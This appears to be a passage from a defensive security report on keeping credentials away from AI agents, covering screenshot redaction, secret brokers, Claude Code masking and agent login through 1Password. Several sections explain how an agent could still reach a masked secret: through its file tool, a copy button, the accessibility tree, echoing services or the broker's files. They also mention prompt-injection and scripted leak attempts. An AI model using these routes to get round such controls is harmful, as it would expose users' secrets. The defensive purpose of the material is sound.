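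The average also combines very different results from mock and real apps. In mock apps built for the experiment, leakage fell from 1.000 to 0.217. In Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos, it fell only from 0.433 to 0.347, and the number of completed tasks fell from eight of nine to seven. Nine tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but these apps most resemble what people have on their phones. Open-ended requests, such as finding the latest receipt, were particularly difficult because CAPED has to show more of the app when it has no specific name to look for.

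CAPED also lowered the agent's success rate on AndroidWorld, a standard set of phone tasks, from 66.4% (77 of 116 tasks) with raw screenshots to 55.2% (64 tasks). With CAPED, the agent failed 19 tasks it had completed with raw screenshots and completed six it had failed, so some of the difference may be chance. Inspection showed that CAPED had seldom covered a button the agent needed. More often, the altered screenshots led the agent to take a different series of actions, or it ran out of steps before it recovered.

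Redaction added about 2.3 seconds to each step, bringing the total to almost 11 seconds. But the researchers ran CAPED on a computer with a separate service for the larger models, so these figures don't show how fast it would be on a phone.

### Missed secrets on developers' screens

Most of the private facts in that experiment weren't credentials. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, September 2026) tested screens much closer to the web-shop developer's. Its eight templates include an editor showing a `.env` file, a terminal listing environment variables, a build log and a private SSH key. The researchers filled them with invented secrets and customer details, then rendered each screen in 12 versions that combined a light or dark display, three text sizes, and the presence or absence of compression typical of screen sharing.

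An OCR program converted each image to text. PerceptFence then searched the text using rules that match signs of a secret, such as key formats and certain variable names. Negi and Beshane wrote new rules using five of the templates. They then froze the rules and tested the system on 480 new screens, including 180 from three templates they had set aside.

PerceptFence removed 889 of the 968 secrets and personal details that the OCR program had read (91.8%). Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal information, removed 58.1%, and gitleaks, a scanner for secrets in code, removed 17.9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Presidio and gitleaks because each is designed for only part of the job. Gitleaks, for example, caught every Slack token but doesn't look for personal details. PerceptFence did better on the unfamiliar templates, at 97.4%, so its rules weren't just fitted to the screens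 used to write them, although the same people wrote the rules and designed all the screens.

The misses fell mainly into three groups:

- Names in ordinary text. PerceptFence caught 49.2% of people's names, compared with 73.3% for Presidio, because a name has no fixed format for a rule to match.
- OpenAI project keys. It caught seven of 13. In the others, the OCR program had added a space or dropped a hyphen near the start of the key, so the rule no longer matched.
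- Private SSH keys. It caught 17 of 26 lines. The OCR program had turned the hyphens around the key's heading into long dashes, which the rule didn't allow for.

A person or a model could easily read most of the key despite such small errors, but an exact rule can't match text that contains them. A developer could fix these two rules in minutes, although another OCR program would probably make different mistakes.

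The 91.8% figure also leaves out 592 planted values, more than a third of the total, that the OCR program garbled too badly to count. Excluding them makes sense if the assistant receives only the OCR text. But most computer-use agents receive the image, and a modern vision model might read a value that the OCR program couldn't. If a redaction tool used the same OCR program to decide which pixels to cover, it might leave some of those values visible. PerceptFence's result therefore probably overstates how well this approach would protect a screenshot.

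PerceptFence also removed text the developer needed. On the three unfamiliar templates, it kept only 76.3% of the words that mattered for the task. It deleted the name `payments-db` all 50 times because the word "secret" came just before it. It also misclassified a server's address as an email address all 45 times and removed it, so an agent debugging that server would have lost an address it needed.

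### Finding private information on a crowded desktop

A vision model might do better than fixed rules because it can use context. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, first released January 2026) tested eight such models on 4,080 screenshots from agents' sessions on Android phones and desktop computers. People had drawn a box around each piece of private information and marked whether the task required it.

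On Android, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time, but found only 52.9% of the individual private items. On the desktop, they judged 63.3% of screenshots correctly and found 13.5% of the items. The share of items they found and also classified correctly by risk level, category and relevance to the task was only 8.8% on Android and 0.6% on the desktop. A redaction tool has to at least locate each private item, and one that tries to keep useful information visible also has to judge whether the item is relevant to the task.

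A model's box had to overlap closely with the human one, so a box that was far too large counted as a miss even if it would have hidden the text. The desktop figure therefore doesn't mean that a masking tool would expose 86.5% of private items. Newer models would probably also do better. But desktop screens are crowded with small text, and the gap between phone and desktop results is so large that phone results are a poor guide for an agent that works on a developer's computer.

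Wang and colleagues also tested software that hid areas people had already marked, so the software didn't have to find them. When it used black boxes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still recover 6.6% of private items from the screenshots, because the annotators had missed some text and the software left it visible. When the software replaced private text with realistic invented text instead, the model recovered 18.8%.

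Even well-placed masks made the agents less accurate. In 970 Android screenshots where the next step was a click, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right place 96.5% of the time without masking and 70.6% with black boxes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 77.5%.

Masking also changed the models' plans, and invented text changed them more than black boxes did. This may be because the instruction still contained the real name. An agent told to message Bob can't find him if the screen shows Peter instead. CAPED avoids this mismatch by using the same label in the instruction and on the screen.

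### How much to cover

Cen and colleagues, whose test of reading private details from phone screenshots was mentioned earlier, also tried three ways of pixelating those details before the model received the image. The simplest covered sensitive regions without first identifying the separate buttons, labels and pictures on the screen. The second identified these elements and covered the sensitive ones. The third did the same but left visible any that the task needed. The table shows how many private details GPT-5-mini could still recover, and how often the agent GUI-Owl-7B chose the action in the recorded answer.

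| What the software covered | Private details recovered | Actions matching the recorded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| Sensitive regions | 69.1% | 53.3% |
| Sensitive elements | 53.8% | 64.2% |
| Sensitive elements the task didn't need | 57.1% | 72.6% |

Covering whole regions was worse on both measures, so identifying the separate elements is worth the effort. Leaving what the task needs visible also looks like a good tradeoff, because the agent's accuracy rose by over eight percentage points while recovered details rose by about three. Masking reduced GUI-Owl-7B's performance the most among the four agents tested. The agents chose actions for recorded screens, so the last column doesn't measure how many tasks they would have completed.

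Every approach left more than half of the private details readable. That improvement might be acceptable for a shopping history, since leaking less of it reveals less, but it isn't acceptable for a payment token, which a thief needs to read only once.

Asking the user doesn't fully solve this. Cen and colleagues showed 16 people screenshots from agents' sessions and asked how much private information was at risk. In 32% of the cases that participants rated as low-risk or uncertain, a model had correctly inferred the information. People tended to overlook indirect clues to details such as a person's interests or job. They would presumably be better at spotting a visible password, but a reveal prompt still depends on the user noticing everything in the area they are about to uncover.

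### When redaction denies reading

Covering a secret with a solid block replaces its pixels, so no model can read the secret from that image. Redaction therefore denies the agent read access to a secret if the software covers it every time it appears, the raw image stays on a trusted device, and no other tool gives the agent the same text.

Keeping the raw image local rules out the easiest way to build a good detector, which is to send each screenshot to a powerful remote model and ask what to hide. *MaskClaw* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared local and remote systems that decide whether to show a screen, mask it or ask the user. The systems that relied entirely on a remote model uploaded every raw screenshot before deciding. MaskClaw kept them all local, but it failed to choose masking for 19.6% of the screens that needed it. A company that already trusts one provider with its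 screenshots might reasonably use that provider to redact them for another, but the first provider would still hold the secrets.

The redaction software also has to process every image the harness sends. A developer who builds on Anthropic's computer use tool can arrange this, because their own application takes the screenshots. Someone using a finished product usually can't insert a filter between the product and its provider. If the application saves the original images in a folder the agent can read, the agent may later open one with its file tool.

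Many agents use more than screenshots. Of ten phone agents and models that Cen and colleagues list, four also read the accessibility tree, and those four had the highest reported scores on AndroidWorld. The agents use different models, so the tree may not explain their scores, but developers have an incentive to include it. CAPED and PerceptFence don't filter the tree, so an agent that receives it along with a masked screenshot can still read the masked text, just as it can read a password field through a script.

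In the web shop, a mask over the editor window would hide the payment token from screenshots, but the agent's file tool could still open `.env`. On the payment company's settings page, a mask could cover the token but leave the "copy" button next to it usable, because the pipeline is designed to preserve buttons. An agent with clipboard access could click the button and read the token. A developer therefore has to apply the same restriction to screenshots, files and the clipboard, which a redaction product that handles only images can't do.

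It's often easier to keep a secret off the agent's screen than to redact it. The web-shop developer can give the agent a separate desktop with only a test browser on it, and keep the editor and the payment company's settings page on their own desktop. This requires no detector and doesn't make the agent worse at clicking. Redaction is more useful for private information on a page the agent has to use, such as a customer's address next to the order it is checking.

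## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

The web shop's tests need the payment token, so the developer can't block every program from reading `.env`. A secret broker avoids this conflict. It is a trusted process that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf, usually by adding it to requests after they leave the sandbox. The agent and the programs it starts see either no credential or a placeholder, which is useless by itself and which the broker replaces with the real value.

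### One request to the payment company

Suppose the developer moves the token out of `.env` and into a broker that runs outside the sandbox, and tells the broker which host may receive it. The agent then runs the tests:

1. The test program reads its payment token from an environment variable, gets the placeholder, and puts it in the `Authorization` header of a request to the payment company.
2. The request goes to the broker, because the sandbox has no other route to the network.
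3. The broker checks that the developer has allowed this token to go to this host.
4. It decrypts the request, finds the placeholder in the header and puts the real token in its place.
5. It opens its own encrypted connection to the payment company, checks the company's certificate and sends the request.
6. The response comes back through the broker, which may search it for the token before passing it to the test program.

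If the payment company refuses the request and the test library prints it in full, the output contains the placeholder instead of the credential. The copies left in the agent's context, the provider's records and the build server's log are therefore useless to a thief.

Debugging gets a little harder. The agent can report that the payment company rejected the token, but it can't inspect the token for typos, so the developer has to check the value in the broker. A misconfigured broker can also produce the same error as a bad token.

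Some brokers don't need a placeholder. In Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), a program in the sandbox sends a request without the credential, and a handler outside the sandbox adds it. As of December 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy. For services the proxy recognizes, such as GitHub and the main model providers, it overwrites whatever the program put in the authentication header. Placeholders are mainly useful for programs that won't start without a key or that check the key's format.

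### Why the broker has to open encrypted traffic

A proxy that only relays an HTTPS connection can't replace a placeholder inside the encrypted request. The broker therefore has to decrypt the request itself, which it does by answering the test program in the payment company's place with a certificate in the company's name. The test program would normally reject that certificate because no authority it trusts has signed it, so the sandbox software or the developer adds the broker's certificate authority to the list that sandboxed programs trust.

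*Connection Escrow* (2026) lists the drawbacks of this arrangement: the proxy holds a key, sees all the plaintext and breaks end-to-end encryption. It proposes instead copying the text from the agent's encryption library just before encryption, and holding back the encrypted data until a checker approves the text. This can block a bad request without decrypting the connection, but it doesn't add the credential that an approved request needs.

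*Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026), which covers a different kind of proxy that uses the same technique, warns that anyone who steals the signing key can impersonate any website to a computer that trusts it. Some applications accept only particular certificates, so they refuse to connect through such a proxy.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) reduces this risk by limiting what the certificate authority can sign for. It is an open-source system that runs each agent job in its own small virtual machine with no network card, so all traffic has to pass through a proxy on the host. Each virtual machine has its own certificate authority, valid only for the hosts that have a secret attached. By default, the proxy does not decrypt traffic to other hosts.

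A broker does not need to intercept requests if the program sends them to the broker directly. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes agents at a healthcare company, each with a broker in a container beside it. Each agent sends its model requests to a local address, and the broker adds the key and forwards them to Anthropic. This works only if the developer can change where the program sends its requests, which is common for model providers' software but less common for an arbitrary test library.

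### Why each secret needs its own list of hosts

If a broker replaced the placeholder in every request, code in the sandbox could send the real token to any server. A malicious package in the web shop's tests could send the placeholder to its author's server, and the broker would insert the real token before forwarding the request. An allowlist of destinations for the whole sandbox isn't enough, because it has to include the package registry, which should not receive the payment token.

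Ghosh ties each secret to one header and to exact hostnames, without wildcards. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy reads, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt. The placeholder works rather like a canary token, since no program should need to send it anywhere else.

Limiting replacement to one header matters because many services store or publish what they receive in the body of a request. If an agent copied a placeholder into a public bug report and the broker replaced it there, the broker would publish the token. Docker's proxy replaces custom placeholders only in headers, but it allows wildcards in hostnames, so a developer can allow a secret to be sent to more hosts than necessary.

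Zhao (2026) points out that restricting a secret to a single host can still be too broad when many customers share that host, so *Aegis OS* also limits each secret to certain kinds of request and paths.

All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed, though these are a developer's checks of their own system. In one, the proxy swapped in a secret when the host was right and blocked it when the header was wrong. Ghosh says the proxy controls which hosts an agent can connect to but doesn't assess what the agent sends them.

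### Masking in Claude Code

As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox could mask a credential instead of blocking access to it. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands receive a placeholder that changes each session, and the sandbox's proxy substitutes the real value in requests to hosts the user has allowed. Masking an environment variable takes one entry in the settings.

The user also has to turn on the experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Without it, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails. This failure is safe, but it can confuse an agent investigating why the payment service rejects its token. The diagnostic command `claude doctor` warns if the setting is missing.

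Each masked credential can have a list of hosts, `injectHosts`. The proxy sends the real value only to hosts on both that list and the sandbox's general allowlist. If the user omits `injectHosts`, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every host on the general allowlist. In the web shop, that would include the package registry, so the developer should always list the payment company's host in `injectHosts`.

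Claude Code ignores masking entries in a repository's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise list its author's server as an allowed host and the proxy would send the user's credential there. Only the user's personal settings, an administrator's managed settings and settings given at launch can authorise a substitution.

Replacing a placeholder with the real secret doesn't work for requests to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, because they don't contain the secret key. The client uses the key to calculate a signature over the request's contents, and AWS repeats the calculation to check it. A signature made with a placeholder is wrong, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real values. It recognises these requests by the placeholder for the access key's identifier, which does travel with the request, so the user has to mask both the identifier and the secret.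 The proxy can't re-sign some kinds of request, including streaming uploads and links that carry their own signature, and it rejects these by default.

When Claude Code masks a file on Linux, a sandboxed command that opens the file reads a copy containing the placeholder. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead, so a tool that needs it to log in doesn't work inside the sandbox. A web-shop developer on a Mac would have to supply the token through an environment variable, which Claude Code can mask on both systems.

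By default, Claude Code replaces the whole file with one placeholder. This works for a file that contains only a key, but an application couldn't load a `.env` file replaced this way. The user can instead give a pattern that matches the secret, and the rest of the file stays readable.

If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the entry by default on Linux, which leaves the real file readable. Anthropic chose this default for credentials that may legitimately be absent. But if the pattern expects the payment company's usual prefix and the company changes its format, the next token would sit in `.env` unmasked, and the tests would keep passing. Setting `onExtractNoMatch` to `deny` avoids this and seems the better choice for any file that is supposed to contain a secret. Claude Code does block files it can't mask safely, such as those that are over 8 MiB or aren't ordinary text.

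Masking applies only to sandboxed commands, so Claude's own file-read tool still opens the original file. A `Read` deny rule would stop that tool, but on Linux it may well also stop the tests from reading the masked copy. Keeping the token out of the project folder and in a masked environment variable avoids the problem. Masking also does little for database passwords, because most database drivers can't connect from the sandbox.

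### GitHub's separate containers

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, the company's service for automated builds, where everything in a job can normally read the same secrets. In its March 2026 account of the design, GitHub splits the job into containers so that the agent's container has no secrets in it:

- The agent's container reaches the internet only through a firewall, which runs in a container of its own.
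- A gateway container starts the MCP servers and is the only component with access to their credentials.
- A proxy container holds the token for the model provider, and the agent sends its requests to the model through it.

The credential that an agent's harness needs to call the model is easy to overlook. Even an agent with no other access usually has this credential within reach, and an attacker who stole it could run up a large bill.

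GitHub acknowledges a trade-off between security and usefulness. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the repository, and reinstalling them in a sealed container would duplicate set-up work and require more hosts on the firewall's allowlist. GitHub instead mounts the virtual machine's entire file system read-only, covers selected paths with empty in-memory folders, and makes this the only file system the agent can see.

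Covering chosen paths has the same weakness as a list of forbidden files, because a secret at a path nobody thought to cover stays readable. Zhao's Aegis OS does the reverse on Linux. It covers every home folder with an empty one, then restores only the compilers and other tools the agent needs, so credential files with unexpected names are hidden too. This is safer, but a build is more likely to fail because something is missing. Neither design hides a secret committed to the repository, because the agent has to read the repository.

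GitHub accepts that an agent without secrets can still do damage through its legitimate access, and it holds the agent's changes until the agent has finished, then checks them.

### Three ways to broker a credential

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a general design. Kenneth Hartman of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published it in March 2026 as an internet draft, a working document submitted to the body that writes internet standards. The draft has no official standing and was due to expire at the end of September.

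The design separates the component that approves requests from the one that handles credentials, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't get the powers of the other. An agent has to explain why it needs access, and the explanation is logged for later investigators. The approving component must ignore the explanation, so that a model misled by an attacker can't get a credential by giving a persuasive reason.

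Hartman describes three models for giving an agent access:

| Model | What the agent receives | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proxy | No credential | Any service | Every call passes through the proxy, which adds delay and can fail |
| B: short-lived token | A limited token that lasts seconds to minutes | Services that can issue such tokens | A thief can use the token until it expires |
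| C: scheduled revocation | The real long-lived credential | Any service | The credential stays valid if revocation fails |

The brokers described so far all follow Model A. Hartman discourages Model C and recommends Model B as the main approach. In Model B, the agent calls the service directly with a temporary or limited credential, so the broker doesn't have to handle every request. AWS, for example, can issue temporary keys, and GitHub can issue tokens limited to particular repositories.

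### The dispute over short-lived tokens

Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, argues that most companies should adopt the proxy first, the reverse of Hartman's recommendation. A short-lived token is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory, and the agent is the component that isn't trusted with secrets. Posta writes for agentgateway, a product that implements Model A, so the argument also promotes that product.

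To protect against token theft, Hartman proposes that the agent generate a pair of keys, the broker tie the token to the public key, and the agent sign each request with the private key. Anyone who copies only the token can't use it. But the service has to check the signature, and Posta points out that hardly any services do. GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most companies' OAuth tokens are plain bearer credentials.

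The two positions overlap. For services that don't check signatures, Hartman has the broker's proxy check the signature and add the real credential, as in Model A. If Posta is right that few services check signatures, a company that uses them wherever Hartman calls for them would still send most of its calls through the proxy. However, the draft's basic tier omits signatures, so a company that stopped there would be giving agents ordinary short-lived bearer tokens.

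How much a short token lifetime helps depends on how quickly a thief uses the token. In the Dragos experiment, attackers tested some stolen AWS keys within hours, and a five-minute token would have expired by then. A short lifetime would give little protection against a malicious package that runs beside the agent and can use the token immediately. Model A therefore seems the better default for a service that a proxy can handle. A broker can also obtain a short-lived token and use it without giving it to the agent, which limits the damage if someone breaks into the broker. Posta's gateway can do this for services that support it.

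*Agent Authenticator* proposes removing the bearer secret. The agent's machine would instead hold a private key in hardware that can't export it, similar to a person's passkey. That would settle the dispute for any service that adopted it, but a developer needs a solution before the payment company does.

### What CapSeal measured

Jin, Guo and Cheung built a broker that gives an agent less freedom than a proxy does (*CapSeal*, 2026). The agent asks for permission to perform a particular action and receives a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. For a web request, the broker checks the method, host, path and size, rejects any authentication header the agent supplies, and checks that the body has the permitted structure. It adds the credential and sends the request only after these checks pass.

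For SSH, the broker runs the remote command itself and returns the output. Jin and colleagues chose this over SSH agent forwarding, Docker's default method, because a process that can request signatures still has powerful access that is hard to limit. Their broker accepts only approved commands and checks the remote machine's identity against a stored key.

The April 2026 paper compares CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent the secret directly:

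| Measure | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key leaked in web request trials | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH secret leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Credential used outside its permitted scope | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate task completed | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first row is the clearest result, and the design nearly guarantees it, because an agent that never receives a key can't print it. The trials used fixed prompts and scripted drivers to try to make the agent reveal the key, so the baselines' score of 1.000 doesn't mean that agents with keys always leak them in ordinary work.

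The third row provides no evidence that CapSeal's restrictions prevented anything, because no system, including the two without a broker, used a credential outside its scope. The reported confidence interval runs up to 3.7%, which corresponds to about 100 trials with no failures. The SSH leakage result has the same problem. A better test would use attacks that succeed against the baselines.

Jin and colleagues also measured delay, with 500 trials for each system and protocol. The broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command sent over a connection that was already open. This nearly doubled the time for the web request, but only because the server was on the same machine and answered in 0.160 milliseconds. A real call to a payment company takes far longer than either delay, so nobody would notice a local broker's checks. A broker elsewhere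 on the network adds travel time, the delay that concerns Hartman.

### Corvic's test of its own vault

With Corvic Security Vault, a credential broker, the agent's code refers to an outside service by an identifier, and the vault adds the credential to the outgoing request. Kenney and colleagues tested the broker, their own company's product, in September 2026. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports two experiments they ran inside the product's Python sandbox, each with access to one outside service.

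All 16 security probes gave the result that Kenney and colleagues had specified in advance. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code contained no credential. The sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 common credential locations held no secret. Three services that repeat back whatever they receive returned no credential, and a request to OpenAI failed for lack of one, so the vault wasn't sending the GitHub token to unrelated hosts. The successful GitHub request also rules out a sandbox with no network connection, which would have passed most of the other probes.

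The other service, a source of economic data called FRED, refused the request because the vault had stored the key as a header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure, so it doesn't count against the 16. A broker has to send each credential in the form the service accepts, and it could get this wrong with each new service.

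They also scored eight threats with and without the vault, multiplying a rating for likelihood by one for impact, each from 1 to 5:

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the running environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connection with too much authority | 20 | 15 |
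| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the company's judgement of its own product. The drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets looks optimistic, because a vault gives people less reason to paste a key into a chat but doesn't stop them. The small drop for connections with too much authority is more believable, since a vault doesn't reduce what a token is allowed to do.

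The experiments left a good deal untested:

- redirects from one host to another, and hostnames whose address changes between the check and the connection
- tokens that a service issues when it renews a login
- sessions with MCP servers, and tools that control a browser
- an allowed service that an attacker has taken over
- repeated trials and many requests at once

Kenney and colleagues also didn't verify how the vault encrypts and stores credentials, separates its customers, limits administrators' access or keeps its logs. An outside tester with access to the system would need to check these.

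### Secrets that come back in the response

A broker keeps the token out of the request the agent sees, but the service may return the token in its response, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers.

An agent can receive the real credential if the website it contacts through a broker repeats back what it was sent. This happens in *How Agent Vault Works*, a demonstration by Infisical, a company that sells secret management. Claude Code sends a placeholder to a website that returns whatever it receives. The broker, Agent Vault, replaces the placeholder with the stored credential, and the website returns that credential to Claude Code. The demonstration proves that the swap works, as Infisical says, but it also gives the agent the secret, which Infisical promises on the same page will never happen. The echo services in the Corvic experiment returned no credential because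 the vault had no instruction to send them one.

Some brokers search responses for the secret and mask it. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret into a request, it searches the response for the original value and three common encodings. Docker warns that this "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden." The proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which carry a continuing two-way exchange, and it can't recognise a secret that the service has split across several fields. It blocks partial responses and those it can't decode. Ghosh's proxy does much the same and also blocks WebSocket connections to hosts that have a secret attached. Either filter can break a program that needs the original response.

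The search fails completely when a service issues a new credential, because the broker doesn't have the new value to search for. When a program signs in, it usually sends one credential and receives a token to use from then on. Docker's proxy handles the sign-in exchanges it recognizes and gives the sandbox a stand-in for the new token, although an add-on can turn this off. An ordinary API call that creates a key is harder to handle. If the payment company lets its customers create keys that way, the web-shop developer has to make sure the agent can't make that call. It is therefore safest to give the broker a credential that can't create others.

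### When someone breaks into the broker

A broker puts credentials that were once scattered across configuration files in one place. Hartman rates a break-in at the broker as the only critical threat in the design. Posta's gateway keeps every user's tokens for GitHub, Slack and other services in a database, which Posta admits is "a high-value target."

In March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into published versions of LiteLLM, a gateway similar to a credential broker. Companies use it to route requests to model providers, and it holds the keys for those providers. Hartman reports that the code took SSH keys, cloud credentials, model keys and `.env` files from machines that ran those versions, and cites an estimate of about 500,000 affected corporate identities. A company that adopts a broker has to keep it updated, but any update could contain malicious code.

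An agent may be able to read a broker's files or memory without breaking in if the broker runs on the same computer and under the same account. Infisical says that its local set-up provides no isolation and recommends a separate machine for teams. Varlock, a tool that supplies secrets to programs, describes a background process that decrypts secrets for any program that connects to it, so a rule against reading its files doesn't stop a sandboxed program from connecting and requesting them. Varlock's macOS sandbox blocks that connection separately, along with access to the system keychain and to an unlocked 1Password session.

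The programs that fetch secrets for the broker need the same protection. Docker can run a command on the host to get a credential when the proxy needs one. Docker advises users to keep that command, and any code it loads, out of folders the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, the agent could change the code and have it run on the host.

A broker also protects only the copies of a credential that it replaces. If the web-shop developer puts the payment token in a broker but leaves the old line in `.env` or the project's commit history, the agent can still read the token there. It could then call the payment company directly, unless the network rules prevent that. The developer should therefore issue a new token when setting up the broker, give it only to the broker, and revoke the old one.

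## How can an agent log in without seeing or typing a password?

A broker can add the payment token to an API request, but signing in to a website usually means filling in a form. Suppose the web-shop developer asks an agent to open the payment company's website and find out why the company is rejecting the token. If the agent types the password, the model must have it. To avoid this, a password manager can fill in the form while the agent isn't reading the page, the developer can type the password, or a hosted browser can fill in a login that the developer stored earlier. The agent is still signed in afterwards, so it can do much of what someone with the password could do.

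### Sending keystrokes and observing them

A computer-use agent types by writing a tool call containing the text, which the harness turns into keystrokes. The login page shows only dots, but the model has written out the full password. It must also have read the password earlier, for example in the developer's message or in a file. Both copies are in the context, so the provider receives them and the harness may save them.

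An agent that can only send keystrokes can't record what a person types. If the developer types the password into the form by hand, an agent watching through screenshots learns at most the password's length, from the number of dots. An agent with a shell could start a program that records the keyboard, but whether that works depends on the operating system.

### Who may record the keyboard

macOS has a permission for this named Input Monitoring. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* describes it as access to the keyboard, mouse or trackpad "even while you're using other apps". A different permission, Accessibility, lets an app control the Mac. According to Apple's *App privacy access settings*, as of October 2026, the user has to approve such access, and a company can use device management to set which approved apps have access to input devices.

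OpenAI lists Screen Recording and Accessibility as the permissions that ChatGPT's computer use needs on a Mac. Input Monitoring isn't on the list, which makes sense for an agent that looks at the screen and types. But these permissions are less separate than their names suggest, because macOS also lets a program with Accessibility access intercept keystrokes on their way to other apps. A user who grants Accessibility access is therefore trusting the app not to intercept what they type elsewhere.

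The macOS feature Secure Input gives passwords some extra protection. While it is on, only the frontmost app can read keystrokes, even if the user has allowed other apps to monitor them, as alexwlchan explains in *Finding the app/process that's using Secure Input*. Chromium (2018), the open-source project behind Chrome, includes code that turns it on for password entry. Users can turn it on in Terminal from a menu, according to Apple's *Use secure keyboard entry in Terminal on Mac*. Sometimes an app fails to turn it off again, and tools that expand abbreviations as the user types stop working.

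Secure Input can't protect a password from the program the developer is typing into. If the developer types a password at Claude Code's prompt in Terminal, Terminal still passes the password to Claude Code.

On Linux, the answer depends on the system that draws the windows. In *There are things that do not work on Wayland yet*, farnz (2025) points out that X11, the older system, has never sent every keystroke to every program, but a program can list all the open windows and listen to any of them. Wayland, the newer system, doesn't let applications snoop on each other's input or generate input that appears to come from the user, according to LWN, a Linux news site.

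An agent on a Wayland desktop therefore needs another way to type, such as a portal, a service that asks the user for permission on an application's behalf. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* documentation describes a dialog in which the user typically chooses which devices to share and, if the application asked for it, which screen content. The permission can end with the session, last while the application is running, or persist until the user revokes it. Flatpak's *Input Capture* describes a stricter arrangement for applications that capture input, which cannot start capturing immediately. An application can mark lines on the screen that should start the capture when the pointer crosses them, but the compositor (the program that draws the desktop) decides when that has happened.

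These limits don't apply to a program that can read the kernel's input devices directly. AutoKey, a tool that automates typing, uses those devices to monitor and send keystrokes on Wayland. By default, only the administrator can use the device for sending keystrokes, so AutoKey's users need to give their own account access to it. An unsandboxed agent running under the same account would then have that access too.

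Windows gives each process an integrity level and stops processes from sending input to windows at a higher level or recording what the user types there. This protects programs running as administrator from ordinary ones. But a browser and a harness normally run at the same level, so it doesn't protect a website password from a program that the agent starts. Windows also hasn't traditionally required desktop programs to get the user's permission to watch the keyboard. A developer who gives an agent a shell on Windows or X11 should therefore rely on a sandbox or a separate machine to protect what they type.

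### The clipboard

Writing to the clipboard and reading from it are also separate capabilities. If the developer copies a password and the agent presses the paste shortcut in the login form, the tool call contains only the shortcut, which is better than having the agent type the password. But any tool that reads the clipboard can still return the password, and if the agent pastes it into a search box by mistake, the next screenshot shows it.

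Operating systems offer less control over the clipboard than over the keyboard. Apple's October list of privacy settings has entries for screen recording and input monitoring but none for the clipboard. X11 and Windows generally let any program in the user's session read the clipboard. The Linux portal is more precise. According to Flatpak's documentation, it returns clipboard access separately from the list of devices the user selected, so an agent could have access to the keyboard without the clipboard.

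The developer can also avoid copying passwords. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in May that a 1Password beta could fill logins in supported Mac desktop apps through Apple's AutoFill. Before that, users usually had to copy and paste the password from 1Password.

### How 1Password for Claude fills a login form

1Password for Claude lets Claude use logins stored in 1Password on websites it operates through its Chrome extension. MacRumors (2026) reported that it launched in July, for Mac only. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes it as a beta for paid plans.

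The user first pairs the two desktop apps. 1Password, in an undated description of the security design, explains that it checks the Claude app's code signature and confirms that Anthropic published the app, then asks the user to approve the pairing. After that, a login to the payment company's website would go like this:

1. Claude reaches the login page and asks 1Password for access, describing what it is trying to do. 1Password uses the description to find matching logins but treats it as an unverified claim.
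2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user which login Claude is requesting. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse, and confirms with biometrics such as a fingerprint.
3. The desktop app sends the approved login to 1Password's browser extension over an encrypted channel. The extension keeps it encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk.
4. Claude stops reading the page. 1Password checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, then fills in the form and submits it.
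5. 1Password verifies that the submission happened. If it failed, 1Password clears every value it filled in, and only then does Claude start reading the page again.

Claude can see the login's title, its username or email address, and the websites saved with it. Otherwise it learns only whether each step succeeded. The extension deletes the login when Claude reports that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first.

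Biometric approval is especially useful when an agent controls the screen, because the agent could click an ordinary "Allow" button itself but can't supply a fingerprint.

The fourth step depends on Anthropic's software, because 1Password can clear a form but can't stop Claude from viewing the page. 1Password's description includes no test results for this. The pause applies only to Claude, so another program that can read the page at that moment could still get the password.

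1Password's extension also has an Agentic Mode, which turns on when an agent takes control of a browser tab, even if the user hasn't connected 1Password to Claude. It removes 1Password's suggestions and notifications from the page, so the agent can't click one to fill in a login the user never approved.

1Password says the integration may not work on websites where people sign in through Google or a similar service. More seriously, 1Password accepts the risk that an attacker who can run code under the user's account may interfere with its protections. An unsandboxed coding agent can already run code under that account, so a developer who uses a coding agent with 1Password should sandbox the agent's shell.

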